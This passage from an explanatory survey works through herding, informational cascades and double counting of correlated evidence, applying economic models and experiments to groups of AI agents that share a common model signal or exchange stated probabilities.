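Correlation can also cause herding through concern for reputation. Awaya and Krishna describe a model by Scharfstein and Stein (1990) in which two investors want to appear competent. Informative signals are identical and uninformative ones are independent, so agreement makes both investors look well informed, and the second copies the first. Without correlated signals, the model has no herding. Agents who care only about the right answer don't have this motive to copy.

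### One AI signal that many agents consult

Wang describes financial analysts who decide in turn whether to recommend a stock. The two states are equally likely. A single AI signal, with its own precision, is drawn before anyone acts. Each analyst then consults the AI with probability λ, and otherwise receives an independent signal. All AI users see the same signal and have no other private evidence. Everyone sees the earlier actions but can't tell which of the earlier analysts used the AI.

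Observers must therefore infer both the state and the AI signal. A run of H actions makes state H more likely, and it also raises the probability that the AI signal was h and that many analysts merely repeated it.

Wang distinguishes two effects that arise when one signal is used repeatedly. Runs of identical actions become more common, which is the echo-herding effect. Rational observers know this and give such runs less weight, which is the echo-discount effect.

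A simple case shows the size of the discount. Suppose everyone has worked out the AI signal and the public belief leans towards H, but independents still follow their own signals. AI users now have no private information, so they choose H. If independents have a precision of 0.7 and one agent in ten uses the AI, another H action adds 0.68 to the log-odds instead of 0.85. If half the agents use the AI, it adds only 0.27. An L action still counts in full, because only an independent would have chosen it. Awaya and Krishna's agents likewise discount a repeat and give full weight to a change.

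Which effect dominates depends on how precise the AI is.

Suppose the AI's signal is less precise than the independents' signals. If the first action is H and the next agent is an AI user who sees l, the first agent must have been an independent, because an AI user would have chosen L. The independent's signal is more precise, so the AI user defers to it and chooses H. An AI user who sees h also chooses H. AI users thus start to herd before independents do, and their actions no longer reveal anything about the AI signal. If an independent then chooses L and cancels the lead, AI users go back to following the AI. The same signal can therefore break a tie more than once without the public ever learning what it was.

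The effect of AI use on accuracy depends on how agents break ties. If agents follow their own signals when tied, any share of AI users raises the chance of a wrong cascade. If they toss a coin, a small share lowers that chance and a share above one half raises it.

The improvement at small shares comes from breaking a tie and has little to do with AI. Without AI users, a second agent whose signal contradicts the first action is indifferent between the two actions and tosses a coin, which hides its signal. If the first agent might have used a weak AI, its action is slightly less convincing. The second agent then strictly prefers to follow its own signal, and its action reveals that signal to everyone after it.

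Wu (2015), in *Helpful laymen in informational cascades*, had already found that a small enough group of agents with less accurate signals makes correct cascades more likely under almost every tie-breaking rule. Wu's agents have no common source, so the benefit doesn't require one.

If the AI signal is more precise than the independents' signals and the first agent chooses H, every later independent also chooses H, because the first agent may have used the AI signal. An AI user that sees l still chooses L, however long the run of H choices, because it knows that the first agent was an independent with weaker evidence and that the others only copied. Its choice reveals the AI signal to everyone.

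Runs of identical actions are therefore fragile until the first AI user appears. If one agent in ten uses the AI, a run of twenty agents still has a 12% chance of containing no AI user.

Once the AI signal is public, it can overrule the independents only if it outweighs two contrary signals, the first agent's and the next agent's. Two agreeing signals of precision 0.7 are right with probability 0.845, so the AI signal's precision must exceed 0.845. If it does, every independent follows the AI from then on. If the AI signal agrees with the first action instead, the run continues.

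The group therefore ends up wrong if and only if the AI is wrong. The share of AI users affects how soon the group settles on a decision but not which decision it reaches. Even if only 1% of agents consult the AI, the other 99% contribute nothing to the final decision.

### Why a better AI can make the group worse

An AI signal with a precision between 0.70 and 0.845 is better than any independent's signal. If it contradicts the first action, though, the public belief moves back into the range where independents follow their own signals, and their choices can then confirm or overturn the AI's answer.

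Wang plots the error rate for independents with a precision of 0.7 and an AI share of one in ten. The error rate generally falls as the AI improves, but it jumps at two points. Wang's slides don't include proofs, but solving the model directly at these values reproduces both jumps.

The larger jump is at the 0.845 threshold. When the AI's precision is just below it, the group escapes from a wrong AI signal 33% of the time, abandons a correct one less than 2% of the time, and errs 11.7% of the time overall. Just above the threshold, the group can do neither and errs 15.5% of the time, even though the AI is hardly any more accurate. The AI's precision must rise almost four points, to about 0.88, before the group's error rate returns to 11.7%.

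The smaller jump is at a precision of 0.734, where the error rises from 16.8% to 19.7%. After the AI signal comes out, restarting the cascade takes two further actions in the AI's favour below that precision, but only one above it.

The same calculation gives a less obvious result. If the AI's precision is anywhere between 0.70 and about 0.80, the group errs more often than the 15.5% of the standard model with no AI at all, provided that tied agents there follow their own signals. Every AI user has better evidence than every independent, and only one agent in ten is an AI user, yet the group does worse. (If tied agents in the standard model toss a coin, its error is 25%, and adding the AI helps.)

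Even when signals have no common source, greater accuracy can make wrong cascades more likely. Pastine and Pastine (2006), in *Signal Accuracy and Informational Cascades*, found that this sometimes happened when they simulated the 1992 model with slightly asymmetric signal accuracy. The reason it happens in Wang's model applies generally. A cascade starts at a threshold, so a tiny improvement in what agents already know can stop them from revealing information worth much more.

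### When every agent sees the AI signal as well as its own

Each of Wang's agents has either the common signal or a private one, but in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) every agent has both. The agents represent social-media users who judge whether a news story is true. Each user has a private impression, sees an AI label that is the same for everyone, and sees earlier users' verdicts.

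Because the label is public, it enters the public belief once, at the start. If it is at least as precise as a private impression, the first user follows it regardless of their own impression, and a cascade on the label begins. When the two are equally precise, this assumes that tied users side with the label. A thousand unanimous verdicts then contain no more evidence than the label alone, which is 1.73 in log-odds for a label with a precision of 0.85.

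A less precise label only gives one side a head start. A single impression that agrees with it starts a cascade in its favour, while a cascade against it needs a net lead of two contrary impressions. If the label is right, the chance u of a correct cascade satisfies

u = q + (1−q)·q·u, so u = q / (1−q+q²)

The first term covers a correct first impression, and the second covers a wrong impression followed by a correct one, which returns the process to its starting point. At q = 0.7 this gives 88.6%. If the label is wrong, the group needs two correct impressions to overturn it, and its chance of doing so is q²/(1−q+q²), or 62.0%.

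These figures imply an upward jump in error much larger than either of Wang's. If users know the label's true precision, the group errs about 19% of the time when that precision is just below 0.70, and 30% of the time when it reaches 0.70. The precision must rise to about 0.81 before the group is as accurate as it was just below 0.70.

Lu and colleagues also consider users who treat an accurate label as weak evidence and so keep using their own impressions. This does better than full deference unless the label's true precision is above 0.845. Wang's threshold for a strong AI is also 0.845, and both equal the accuracy of two agreeing private signals.

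People don't defer as readily as the theory predicts. Lu and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with 480 sequences of 11 participants. The AI was right 75% of the time, while participants' own impressions were right only 51.5% of the time. Given those figures, a participant who weighed the evidence correctly would have given the AI about 18 times as much weight as their own impression. On average, participants who formed an impression before seeing the AI's output gave the AI about half as much weight as that impression. About a fifth of participants were in a group that gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression. If everyone did the same, a cascade would start at once.

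Participants gave the AI too little weight, so their choices continued to reveal their private evidence. That evidence had little value, because their impressions were barely more accurate than chance. The study covers one experiment, and its estimated weights depend on its model of how participants chose.

The paper's most effective remedy is to give each user a separate AI signal. In simulations with a mixture of sceptical and trusting users, this raised the group's accuracy from 85% to 99% for an AI with a precision of 0.85, and from 77% to 88% for one with a precision of 0.60. But the simulated signals are independent given the state. Separate runs of one language model make nearly the same errors, and the errors of different models are still partly correlated, so the simulated gains are an upper limit for systems built from current models.

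Another remedy is to call in an expert when a cascade forms slowly, since groups take longer to agree on a wrong label than on a correct one. This warning sign disappears when users trust the AI too much, because cascades then form immediately whether the AI is right or wrong. In the mixed group with the stronger AI, slow formation triggered a review in only 13% of cases.

### Which pattern fits language models

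Correlation between neighbours removes much less evidence than correlation from one common source. In Awaya and Krishna's model, the correlation between two agents' signals fades with distance, from p for neighbours to p² for agents two places apart, and so on. If p is one third, a hundred signals hold about as much evidence as fifty independent ones, and a longer line always holds more. If instead a common source gives every pair of signals a correlation of one third, a plain average of a hundred signals holds less evidence than three independent ones, and adding more agents hardly helps.

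Overlapping training data produces the second pattern, because two copies of an AI model share the same weights however far apart they act in the sequence. The neighbour pattern better fits some kinds of shared documents. Agents who query a search tool within minutes of each other may well read the same pages, while those who query it weeks apart may not. A group can have both kinds of correlation, and neither model covers that case.

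Wang's model is the closer match for shared training data, but it assumes that AI users' signals are perfectly correlated, which Wang lists as a limitation to address in future work. The assumption is a fair approximation for copies of one model but a poor one for models from different families.

Both common-signal models also assume that agents can tell shared evidence from private evidence. Wang's AI users know that they consulted the AI, and the social-media users see the label separately from their own impressions. But a language-model agent has a single view of the question, which mixes the effects of its weights, prompt and documents. It may know that other agents run on the same model without knowing which of its beliefs they share.

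The delay that sometimes helps Awaya and Krishna's agents is also less reliable than their example suggests. In their example, a herd on L becomes harder to start because the prior favours H. If the prior is even, two identical opening actions start a cascade at any correlation below one, because the third agent's contrary signal cancels only one of them and the other still provides a little evidence.

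This gives a simple lower limit on the error. Suppose that the prior is even, q is 0.7, tied agents follow their own signals and the first two agents' signals have correlation c. Both are wrong with probability

(1−q)² + c·q(1−q) = 0.09 + 0.21c

and a wrong cascade then begins immediately. With independent signals this happens 9% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5 it happens 19.5% of the time, and at 0.9 about 28% of the time, which is close to the 30% error of a single agent.

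Once c exceeds about 0.31, the first two agents alone produce more wrong cascades than the standard model does in total. Later agents can't reverse that by discounting carefully, because those cascades have already started. Measured error correlations for panels of different models fall on both sides of this value, while those for copies of one model are far above it.

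## Reporting beliefs instead of actions

An agent that chooses H may be 51% or 99% sure of it, and later agents can't tell which. They could if each agent reported its probability of H. When signals are independent, later agents can work out every earlier signal from exact reports.

### Recovering a signal from a report

In the standard model, an agent adds the log-odds of its signal to the public log-odds. If it then reports the total, an observer can reverse the addition:

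signal's log-odds = reported log-odds − previous public log-odds

Suppose q is 0.7 and the first two agents receive h. They report 70% and 84.5%. If agents shared only actions, a cascade would now begin. If they share probabilities instead, the third agent reports 92.7% after an h and 70% after an l. The drop from 84.5% to 70% is 0.85 in log-odds, exactly the weight of one l signal. If the third agent and the next two all receive l, the last two report 50% and 30%, so the reports now favor the opposite conclusion.

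The third agent still chooses H after an l signal, because 70% is more than half, but its evidence reaches the others. The group therefore matches the visible-signals benchmark.

Later agents need only the latest report, since it already includes every earlier signal. An observer who adds up the reports instead of the changes between them counts the early signals many times, a problem covered in the next section.

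### The report has to respond to the signal

Exact reports prevent cascades because any change in an agent's signal changes its report. Bikhchandani and colleagues call such behaviour responsive, a condition they credit to a 2018 paper by the economist S. Nageeb Ali. If actions are always responsive, cascades can't occur. They also cite a 1993 result by Lee, who showed that wrong cascades always arise in his setting when agents choose from a discrete set of actions. Wrong cascades can arise even when the options fill several separate intervals. The experimental study *Fragility of information cascades* makes the same point by comparing choices to words that transmit information, so cascades occur only if agents have much more to convey than their choices can express.

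A continuous scale helps only if agents have a reason to use it. In Banerjee's model the options form a continuous line, but agents are rewarded only for choosing the exactly correct point. The point a predecessor chose has some chance of being correct, while a point just beside it has almost none, so agents copy the predecessor exactly. Vives (2009), in *Learning from others and herding*, therefore requires that rewards increase as an agent's action gets closer to the best one.

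The same condition applies to probabilities. If an agent's score depends only on which side of 50% its report falls, it loses nothing by reporting 99% whenever it leans towards H. Suppose instead that it pays a penalty equal to the squared distance between its report x and the truth, which counts as 1 for H and 0 for L. If its actual probability of H is p, its expected penalty is

p(1−x)² + (1−p)x²

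which is smallest at x = p. A developer who asks agents for probabilities but grades only their final answers has given them no such reason to be exact.

### Coarse reports bring cascades back

Agents often have to choose from a short list, such as "unlikely", "unsure" and "likely". Bikhchandani and colleagues analyze the case where the options are evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1 and each agent incurs the squared penalty. An agent then picks the option closest to its probability, and follows its own signal when two options are equally close. They measure the group's long-run error as the root-mean-square distance between the truth and the option the group settles on.

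With any finite number of options, a cascade eventually starts. The table applies the rules at q = 0.7. The lead is how far h signals must outnumber l signals, or the reverse, for agents to stop revealing what they have seen.

| Options | Spacing | Lead that starts a cascade | Wrong cascades | Long-run error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 points | 2 | 15.5% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 50 points | 0 | All agents stay at 50% | 0.50 |
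| 4 | 33.3 points | 3 | 7.3% | 0.27 |
| 5 | 25 points | 4 | 3.3% | 0.18 |
| 11 | 10 points | 5 | 1.4% | 0.12 |
| 21 | 5 points | 6 | 0.6% | 0.08 |

Going from three options to five cuts the error from 0.5 to under 0.2. Rounding to the nearest ten points is good enough for most purposes if signals are this strong.

Oddly, agents do worse with three options than with two. An agent with an h signal believes H with probability 0.7. If it reports 1, its expected penalty is 0.3, because it is completely wrong 30% of the time. If it reports 0.5, the penalty is 0.25 for certain, so it reports 0.5. An agent with an l signal does the same, so the second agent learns nothing from the first agent's report and faces the same decision, as does everyone after it. The penalty therefore stays at 0.25, whereas with only two options it falls to 0.155 in the long run.

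Agents get stuck in the middle when their signals are weak compared with the spacing of the options. If the number of options M is odd, the first agent chooses the middle whenever q − ½ is less than half the spacing, or equivalently when

M − 1 < 1/(2q − 1)

At q = 0.7 the right-hand side is 2.5, so three options fail and five work. At q = 0.51 it is 50, so 49 options are no better than three, as Bikhchandani and colleagues also find. The next option above 50% is 52.1%, so an agent at 51% rounds down to 50%.

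Reporting beliefs in whole percentages doesn't remove the problem when signals are very weak. At q = 0.51, the first agents reveal what they know in their reports, but the group stops learning when the public belief reaches 88%, and it is wrong 12% of the time. This matters only for very large groups, because it takes about 1,900 agents on average to reach that point.

A coarse message can do much better if agents agree in advance what it should convey. In *Social Learning with Questions* (Schoenebeck, Su and Subramanian, 2018), agents see all earlier actions and may also ask their immediate predecessor one yes-or-no question. Once an H cascade has begun, agents use these questions to find out whether several agents in a row all received h. At q = 0.7, three agents in a row all receive h with probability 34% if the state is H but only 2.7% if it is L. When no such run turns up, L becomes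 more likely, and eventually some agent has reason to break the cascade. The paper proves that one question per agent is enough for the group to learn the truth in the long run.

However, the scheme requires everyone to know the plan of questions and answer truthfully, and many agents must ask questions whose answers help only their successors. An ordinary confidence rating carries more than one bit but is not part of such a plan.

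### Stated confidence in language models

A language model states its confidence by writing a number as text. It can write any percentage, but its effect on cascades depends on how many different values it actually uses and whether its evidence changes which value it reports.

Suppose a model writes "90%" whenever its evidence supports a probability from 70% to 95%, writes "10%" for anything from 5% to 30%, and reports the exact probability in between. The first two agents still reveal their signals. But after two h signals, the third agent's probability is either 92.7% or 70%, and it writes "90%" in both cases. A cascade therefore starts at a lead of two and is wrong 15.5% of the time, just as when agents share only their choices.

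Poor calibration is a different fault. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. If a model always writes "85%" when it should write "70%", a reader who believes the number gives the model's signal twice the weight it deserves. A reader who knows about the exaggeration can correct for it, because each stated value still corresponds to one true value. That correction is impossible in the previous example because the same stated value covers both signals.

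A developer could therefore correct a consistently overconfident model by comparing its stated confidence with its record on questions that have known answers. To find lumping, the developer has to change the evidence in the prompt and check whether the model's stated confidence changes. The test should include evidence against a strong existing consensus, because that is where a cascade would form.

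Sampling a model many times and reporting the share of matching answers gives a finer scale, but that share is not necessarily a calibrated probability. Ding's results for GPT-4.1 suggest that a group that treated it as one could badly overrate the evidence.

### Why noisy reports slow learning down

Random variation in reports causes trouble even if the scale is continuous. Vives models agents who estimate an unknown quantity and see earlier estimates only with added noise. Let v be one over the variance of the error in an agent's own signal, V the same measure for the public estimate, and w the same measure for the noise. Higher values mean more accuracy, or less noise. An agent that combines its information correctly gives its own signal the weight

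a = v / (v + V)

Its signal therefore enters its report at a fraction a of full size, while the noise keeps its full size. The information that the report adds to V is at most a²w. As the public estimate improves, a shrinks towards v/V, so each new report adds only about wv²/V². Adding up these shrinking gains over n reports gives

V ≈ (3wv²n)^(1/3)

V grows in proportion to n without noise, but only in proportion to the cube root of n with noise. An improvement that takes ten rounds without noise therefore takes about a thousand with it. Reducing the noise speeds up learning, but V still grows with the cube root of n.

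Learning never stops completely in this model, but as the public estimate improves, agents rely on it more and their reports reveal less about their own signals. Vives treats a cascade as the extreme form of this effect.

The cube root applies to estimates of a quantity, but yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. When the public belief is 50%, an agent with q = 0.7 reports 70% or 30%, depending on its signal, a gap of 40 points. When the public belief is 99%, it reports 99.6% or 97.7%, a gap of about two points. A variation of a few points between runs in a model's stated confidence hardly matters at the start of a line but can hide a signal near the end.

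One remedy is to have each agent state its own view before it reads anyone else's. Each report then fully reflects the agent's own signal, however much the group already knows. If the signals are independent, accuracy again grows in proportion to the number of reports.

Agents may also stop collecting evidence. Vives describes a version of the model in which agents pay for the accuracy of their own signals. The first small amount of private evidence reduces an agent's expected squared error at the rate 1/V². Once this rate falls below the marginal cost of evidence, agents buy none, and their reports repeat the public estimate. The same could happen to agents that pay for each search or tool call but can read a confident answer for free, even if their reports are exact.

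### What people do with actions and advice

Laboratory experiments can measure beliefs directly while letting participants see only one another's choices. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Çelen and Kariv (2004) gave participants signals from a continuous range and two actions to choose between. Before seeing their signal, participants set a cutoff. The computer recorded action A if the signal was above the cutoff and action B if it was below.

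Unlike the action, the cutoff distinguishes a cascade from a herd. A participant who sets it at the very end of the range is in a cascade, because they will take the same action whatever the signal is. If they set it elsewhere and happen to act like everyone else, they have only joined a herd.

*An Experimental Test of Observational Learning Under Imperfect Information*, a 2005 follow-up by the same two economists, compared people who saw all earlier actions with people who saw only the action just before theirs. A generalised form of Bayesian updating described the first group's behaviour adequately. The second group copied far less often than the first, and less often than the theory predicts.

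People make much better use of advice than of observed actions. In *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning* (Çelen, Kariv and Schotter, 2010), eight participants each drew a number between −10 and 10 and earned $2 for correctly choosing whether the sum of all eight numbers was positive (A) or negative (B). They decided in turn and set cutoffs as before. Some saw only their predecessor's action. Others received one word of advice from their predecessor, A or B, and the predecessor earned $1 if the person advised chose correctly.

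In theory, actions and advice are equally informative, because advisers should recommend whatever they have just done. If the first participant chose A, their number averages 5. The second participant should then choose A unless their own number is below −5, whether they saw the first participant's choice or were advised to choose A.

Participants' cutoffs favoured the advised action 74.1% of the time, but an observed action only 44.2% of the time. They chose correctly in 72.0% of decisions with advice, 62.5% with actions alone, and 76.8% with both. When the action and the advice conflicted, 60.2% of cutoffs favoured the advice and 24.1% went against it.

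Timing doesn't explain the gain. Advisers had seen their own numbers, while the actions came from cutoffs set in advance, so Çelen and colleagues ran another version in which participants saw their number before choosing an action and gave no advice. Accuracy was 63.2%, almost the same as with cutoffs.

The advice, like the action, carried no more than one bit. Çelen and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to participants who followed advice that contradicted their own signals, and suggest that advisers may reconsider before they advise. The benefit thus came from correcting people's reluctance to learn from others, so agents that already follow others readily would gain less from advice.

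### The same probability can rest on different evidence

Every calculation in this section so far assumes that signals are independent given the state. Suppose two agents with no access to each other both report 70% for H. If they received independent signals, their log-odds add up to 1.69 and the pooled probability is 84.5%. If they read the same page and drew the same signal from it, they have only one piece of evidence, and the pooled probability should stay at 70%. The reports are identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell from them which probability is right, even if they are given to more decimal places.

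As in Awaya and Krishna's model, only agreement is ambiguous, but cascades start with agreement. Reports of 70% and 30% must come from different signals, while matching reports may come from the same one.

A reader who knows how often sources overlap can do no more than average over the possibilities. If the two signals have correlation c and q is 0.7, the probability that two agreeing agents are right is

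(0.49 + 0.21c) / (0.58 + 0.42c)

If the agents read the same page half the time, then c = 0.5 and the reader should believe H with probability 75.3%. That is correct on average, but too high when the agents shared a page and too low when they didn't. At a correlation of 0.9, which is typical of copies of one model, the probability is 71%, so the second report adds almost nothing.

The ambiguity also undermines the subtraction used to recover signals in a sequence. A second agent that sees a report of 70% and has its own h signal can't tell whether the report rests on the same signal. If it knows only that c is 0.5, it reports 75.3%. It reports this number whether the first two agents had one piece of evidence or two, so the third agent can't tell which from the report.

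Partial overlap causes the same difficulty even when each agent has some evidence of its own. Suppose two agents have read one page in common and one separate page each. All three pages point to H, and each is a signal of precision 0.7. Both agents report 84.5%, as they would if they had read four different pages between them. The pooled answer, however, is 92.7% for three pages and 96.7% for four. To pool the reports correctly, a reader must subtract the common page's evidence once, but the reader can't tell from either report how much of the 84.5% came from that page.

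Later agents therefore need only an earlier agent's exact probability when signals are independent, but they need more when their evidence may overlap. Exchanging probabilities over several rounds can sometimes reveal more, as a later section explains. A more direct approach is for agents to name the evidence behind each number, so that a reader who sees the same page cited twice can count it once.

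## Double counting when shared reports overlap

Readers who treat overlapping reports as independent count some evidence more than once. Economists call this error correlation neglect. It takes two forms, which differ in how the overlap arises.

Path repetition occurs when a later report already contains an earlier one. Suppose an agent tests a new release of a code library and reports a 70% chance that it has a bug. A second agent reads that report, runs its own independent test, which also points to a bug, and reports 84.5%. If a coordinating agent adds the log-odds of the two reports, it counts the first test twice and reaches 92.7% instead of the correct 84.5%.

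Source overlap occurs when separate reports rest on the same source. Suppose two agents who never see each other's work check whether a company has recalled a product. One finds a newspaper article and the other a trade magazine article, but both journalists worked from the same press release. Each agent reports a 70% chance of a recall, and the coordinator combines the reports as if they were independent and gets 84.5%, although it has only one piece of evidence.

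A log of which agent read which report would show when the same report reached an agent by more than one path, but not when different reports relied on the same source. Shared training data is the hardest case because it causes this second kind of overlap without appearing in any agent's list of documents.

### When every agent adds up every report

Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, study path repetition among agents who report their exact beliefs in turn, each seeing all earlier reports. Their naive agents know that each earlier report reflects that agent's own signal, but overlook that it also reflects the reports before it. If a hundred people in turn choose the same restaurant, a rational observer infers no more than two signals in its favour, while a naive one infers a hundred.

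Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the log-odds of the agents' signals, and r₁, r₂ and so on the log-odds they report. Each naive agent adds all earlier reports to its own signal:

r₁ = s₁

r₂ = r₁ + s₂ = s₁ + s₂

r₃ = r₁ + r₂ + s₃ = 2s₁ + s₂ + s₃

r₄ = r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + s₄ = 4s₁ + 2s₂ + s₃ + s₄

The error begins with the third report. From then on, the weight of the first signal doubles with each report. The first signal always makes up half of the total weight, and the second makes up a quarter.

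The table shows what happens at q = 0.7 if the first two agents receive h and all the others receive l.

| Agent | Signal | Belief in H that the evidence supports | Naive report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | h | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | h | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 3 | l | 70% | 84.5% |
| 4 | l | 50% | 96.7% |
| 5 | l | 30% | 99.9% |
| 6 | l | 15.5% | 99.9999% |

Every signal after the second favours L, yet the group becomes more and more certain of H.

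If only the first agent receives h, the group's reports get stuck at 50% instead. The second agent's l cancels the first report, so it reports 50%. The third agent sees reports of 70% and 50%, treats the 50% as no evidence, and uses its own l to cancel the 70%. It also reports 50%, as does every later agent with an l. After one h and nine l signals, the probability of H given all the signals is only 0.1%, but the tenth agent still reports 50%.

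The next agent to receive an h ends the stalemate by reporting 84.5%, and no later run of l signals can bring the reports back down. The first signal decides the outcome in this example, because the group never leans the other way and eventually becomes certain. The group is wrong 30% of the time, the same error rate as an agent on its own and about twice the 15.5% of the actions-only model in which tied agents follow their own signals.

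The example simplifies Eyster and Rabin's model, in which signals have a continuous range of strengths and any report could have come from a single signal. A binary signal of precision 0.7 can't produce a report of 84.5% by itself, so a naive agent might notice that something is wrong. Eyster and Rabin suggest that the agent treats such a report as the strongest possible signal. The fifth agent in the table would then report 92.7% instead of 99.9%, which is still on the wrong side of 50%.

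In the continuous model, some signals are nearly conclusive, so a rational group always learns the truth eventually. A naive group instead has a positive probability of becoming certain of the wrong state, about 11% in Eyster and Rabin's main simulation. Among agents in the tenth position, 11.2% of naive agents give the wrong state a probability of at least 95%, compared with 0.2% of rational agents. *E-comment on "Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings"* (Sánchez Peña, 2026) identifies a gap in the proof that naive beliefs always converge to certainty and repairs it without changing the result.

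### How this differs from a cascade

Exact reports prevent the classical cascade if readers know how the reports overlap. Naive readers can still reach a wrong consensus, but this failure is different from a classical cascade.

In an actions-only cascade, agents stop revealing their evidence, but the public belief (84.5% at q = 0.7) remains justified. Publishing two contrary signals would bring it back to even odds, however many agents had joined. A naive group keeps revealing evidence, but each report makes the group harder to correct. After the five reports in the table, the sixth agent's starting belief is as strong as 17 h signals, so that agent would need 17 contrary signals to reach 50%.

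Eyster and Rabin also prove a limit on how often rational agents can be confidently wrong. If the two states are equally likely at the start, the chance that a rational agent assigns a probability of at least p to the wrong one is no more than (1−p)/p. Such an agent is therefore at least 99% sure of the wrong answer no more than about 1% of the time, regardless of what evidence it has or how it got it. Developers could use this limit to check a group on yes-or-no questions with known answers. A higher rate of confident errors would show that the group overrates its evidence, though it wouldn't identify double counting as the cause.

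Sharing reports can leave naive agents worse off than working alone. Suppose each agent is scored by the squared penalty from the previous section. In the binary example, a naive group eventually reports 0% or 100% and is wrong 30% of the time, so its penalty averages 0.30. The penalty averages 0.21 for an agent that ignores the others and reports 70% or 30%, and 0.25 for one that always reports 50%. In Eyster and Rabin's simulated example, naive agents still benefit from observing others under the squared penalty, but not if the penalty rises with the fourth power of the error or faster.

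A group that keeps receiving new evidence can still become certain of the wrong answer. Eyster and Rabin give an example with three agents who take turns forever and receive a new signal each time. Any of them could learn the truth from its own signals alone. Each remembers what went into its own earlier reports, which slows the growth in the weight of old signals from a factor of 2 per turn to about 1.6, but the growth is still exponential.

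Naive agents reason correctly if each sees only the report just before its own, because that report already includes every earlier signal once. A pipeline that passes on only the latest belief therefore avoids the risk of path repetition that comes with passing on the full list of earlier beliefs, but source overlap can occur either way.

Eyster and Rabin's naive agents handle a common source better if they know that everyone has seen it. They then understand that others' choices reflect it, so they don't treat agreement as further evidence for it. Without that knowledge, the two kinds of double counting compound each other. If the first two agents in the table had read the same page, the evidence at the fifth report would give H a probability of only 15.5%, but the naive report would still be 99.9%.

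### Why a fixed discount is not enough

An obvious remedy is to give other agents' reports less weight. Suppose every agent multiplies the log-odds of each earlier report by w before adding them up. The weight of the first signal in report k is then

w(1+w)^(k−2)

With w = 0.1, the first signal has about a tenth of the weight of the agent's own signal in the third report. But its weight grows exponentially, and from the 27th report onwards it exceeds the weight of the reporting agent's own signal. At q = 0.7, the discount reduces the chance of a wrong consensus from 30% to about 3%, but the group still becomes completely certain, even when it is wrong.

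Eyster and Rabin (2013) generalize this result in *Extensive Imitation is Irrational and Harmful*. Suppose that whenever some fixed number of an agent's immediate predecessors all raise their log-odds by x, the agent raises its own by at least cx, where c is a constant greater than 1. The group then has a positive probability of becoming certain of the wrong state.

Agents can avoid double counting by averaging the earlier log-odds instead of adding them, so all their predecessors together count as a single report. A group that does this eventually finds the truth but wastes most of its evidence. At q = 0.7, the average report after a hundred agents corresponds to a probability of only about 85%, although the pooled signals would normally justify near certainty.

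Discounting works better if agents already allow for what their predecessors learned from one another. *The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) studies agents who see only actions and reason correctly about how earlier agents learned, but misjudge the quality of those agents' signals. Signals in the model are unbounded. If agents slightly underrate others' signals, their actions reveal more of their own, and the expected number of wrong choices is finite even in an infinite sequence of agents. If they underrate others' signals too much, the group never settles on an action, and if they overrate them, it can settle on the wrong one.

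### When a report should count against its own conclusion

A reader can remove path repetition exactly if it knows who read whose report. In the 2013 paper, Eyster and Rabin show that this often requires giving a report negative weight. Their basic case has four agents. One reports first, two others read that report but not each other's, and the last reads all three. If the first three report log-odds r₁, r₂ and r₃, the last agent should compute

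r₂ + r₃ − r₁ + its own signal

The second and third reports each contain the first, so adding them counts it twice, and subtracting it once corrects the total.

Double counting can make a coordinator confident in a conclusion that the evidence as a whole counts against. Suppose the first agent reads three independent pages that favour H, each a signal of precision 0.7, and reports a 92.7% probability of H. The next two agents each read this report and two further pages that favour L, with different pages for each agent, and each reports 70%. If a coordinator with no evidence of its own adds the log-odds of the three reports, it becomes 98.6% sure of H. But the agents have read three pages for H and four for L, so the correct probability of H is 30%.

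The higher the first report, the stronger the contrary evidence must have been to bring the next two down to 70%. Eyster and Rabin call this negative weighting "anti-imitation", and illustrate it with a tourist who sees locals queueing outside a café. She later learns that the local newspaper, which she assumes they read, gave the café a rave review. If the review is better than the queue had led her to expect, it should lower her opinion of the café, because more of the queue is then due to the review and less to the locals' own experience.

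In the four-agent formula, the weights on the others' reports add up to one. The published abstract of *Extensive imitation is irrational and harmful* states more generally that a rational agent should imitate, on balance, at most one person within any connected group. Evidence from many agents can still count, because a single report can carry it. The negative weights prevent that evidence from being counted twice.

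The coordinator can do this calculation only if it sees the first report and knows that the other two agents read it. If it sees only the two reports of 70%, it can't tell whether they come from weak independent evidence or from a strong common report and strong objections to it.

### Influence that comes from position

In a network where agents talk repeatedly, the same evidence can reach an agent by many routes. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) defines persuasion bias as the failure to account for this repetition. It shows that when agents have this bias, an agent's influence on the group depends on its connections as well as its accuracy.

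This effect can be large. In a simple example, a coordinator exchanges estimates with 99 workers, who don't see one another's estimates. All 100 agents start with independent and equally accurate estimates. In each round, every agent replaces its estimate with the plain average of its own and those it sees.

After one round, the coordinator has the average of all 100 estimates, which is the best answer available. The group would be done if the workers adopted it, but each worker instead averages it with its own estimate. The coordinator then averages the results, and the process repeats until everyone agrees. An agent's final influence is proportional to the number of estimates it averages in each round, which is 100 for the coordinator and 2 for each worker. The coordinator's original estimate therefore gets 34% of the weight in the final answer, although it was only 1% of the evidence.

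The result is a false consensus that is only as accurate as an average of about 8.5 independent estimates, even though the group started with 100 and no two agents shared a source. The coordinator would have the same influence even if its original estimate were the worst in the group.

### Correlation neglect in people

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people correct for overlap when they know exactly how it arose. Participants estimated an unknown number from the signals of four equally reliable computers, A to D. One group saw the four signals directly. The other saw A's signal and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's signal can recover the others from the averages.

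In one task the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, which average 9.88 because A's signal of 12 is included in all four. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

Enke and Zimmermann measure naivety on a scale where 0 means fully correcting for the overlap and 1 means not correcting at all. Participants who saw the averages scored 0.38 higher on average than those who saw the signals, and the two groups' answers differed significantly in nine of the ten tasks. At standard stakes, neglecting the overlap cost participants almost half of their average performance pay. Tripling the stakes made no difference.

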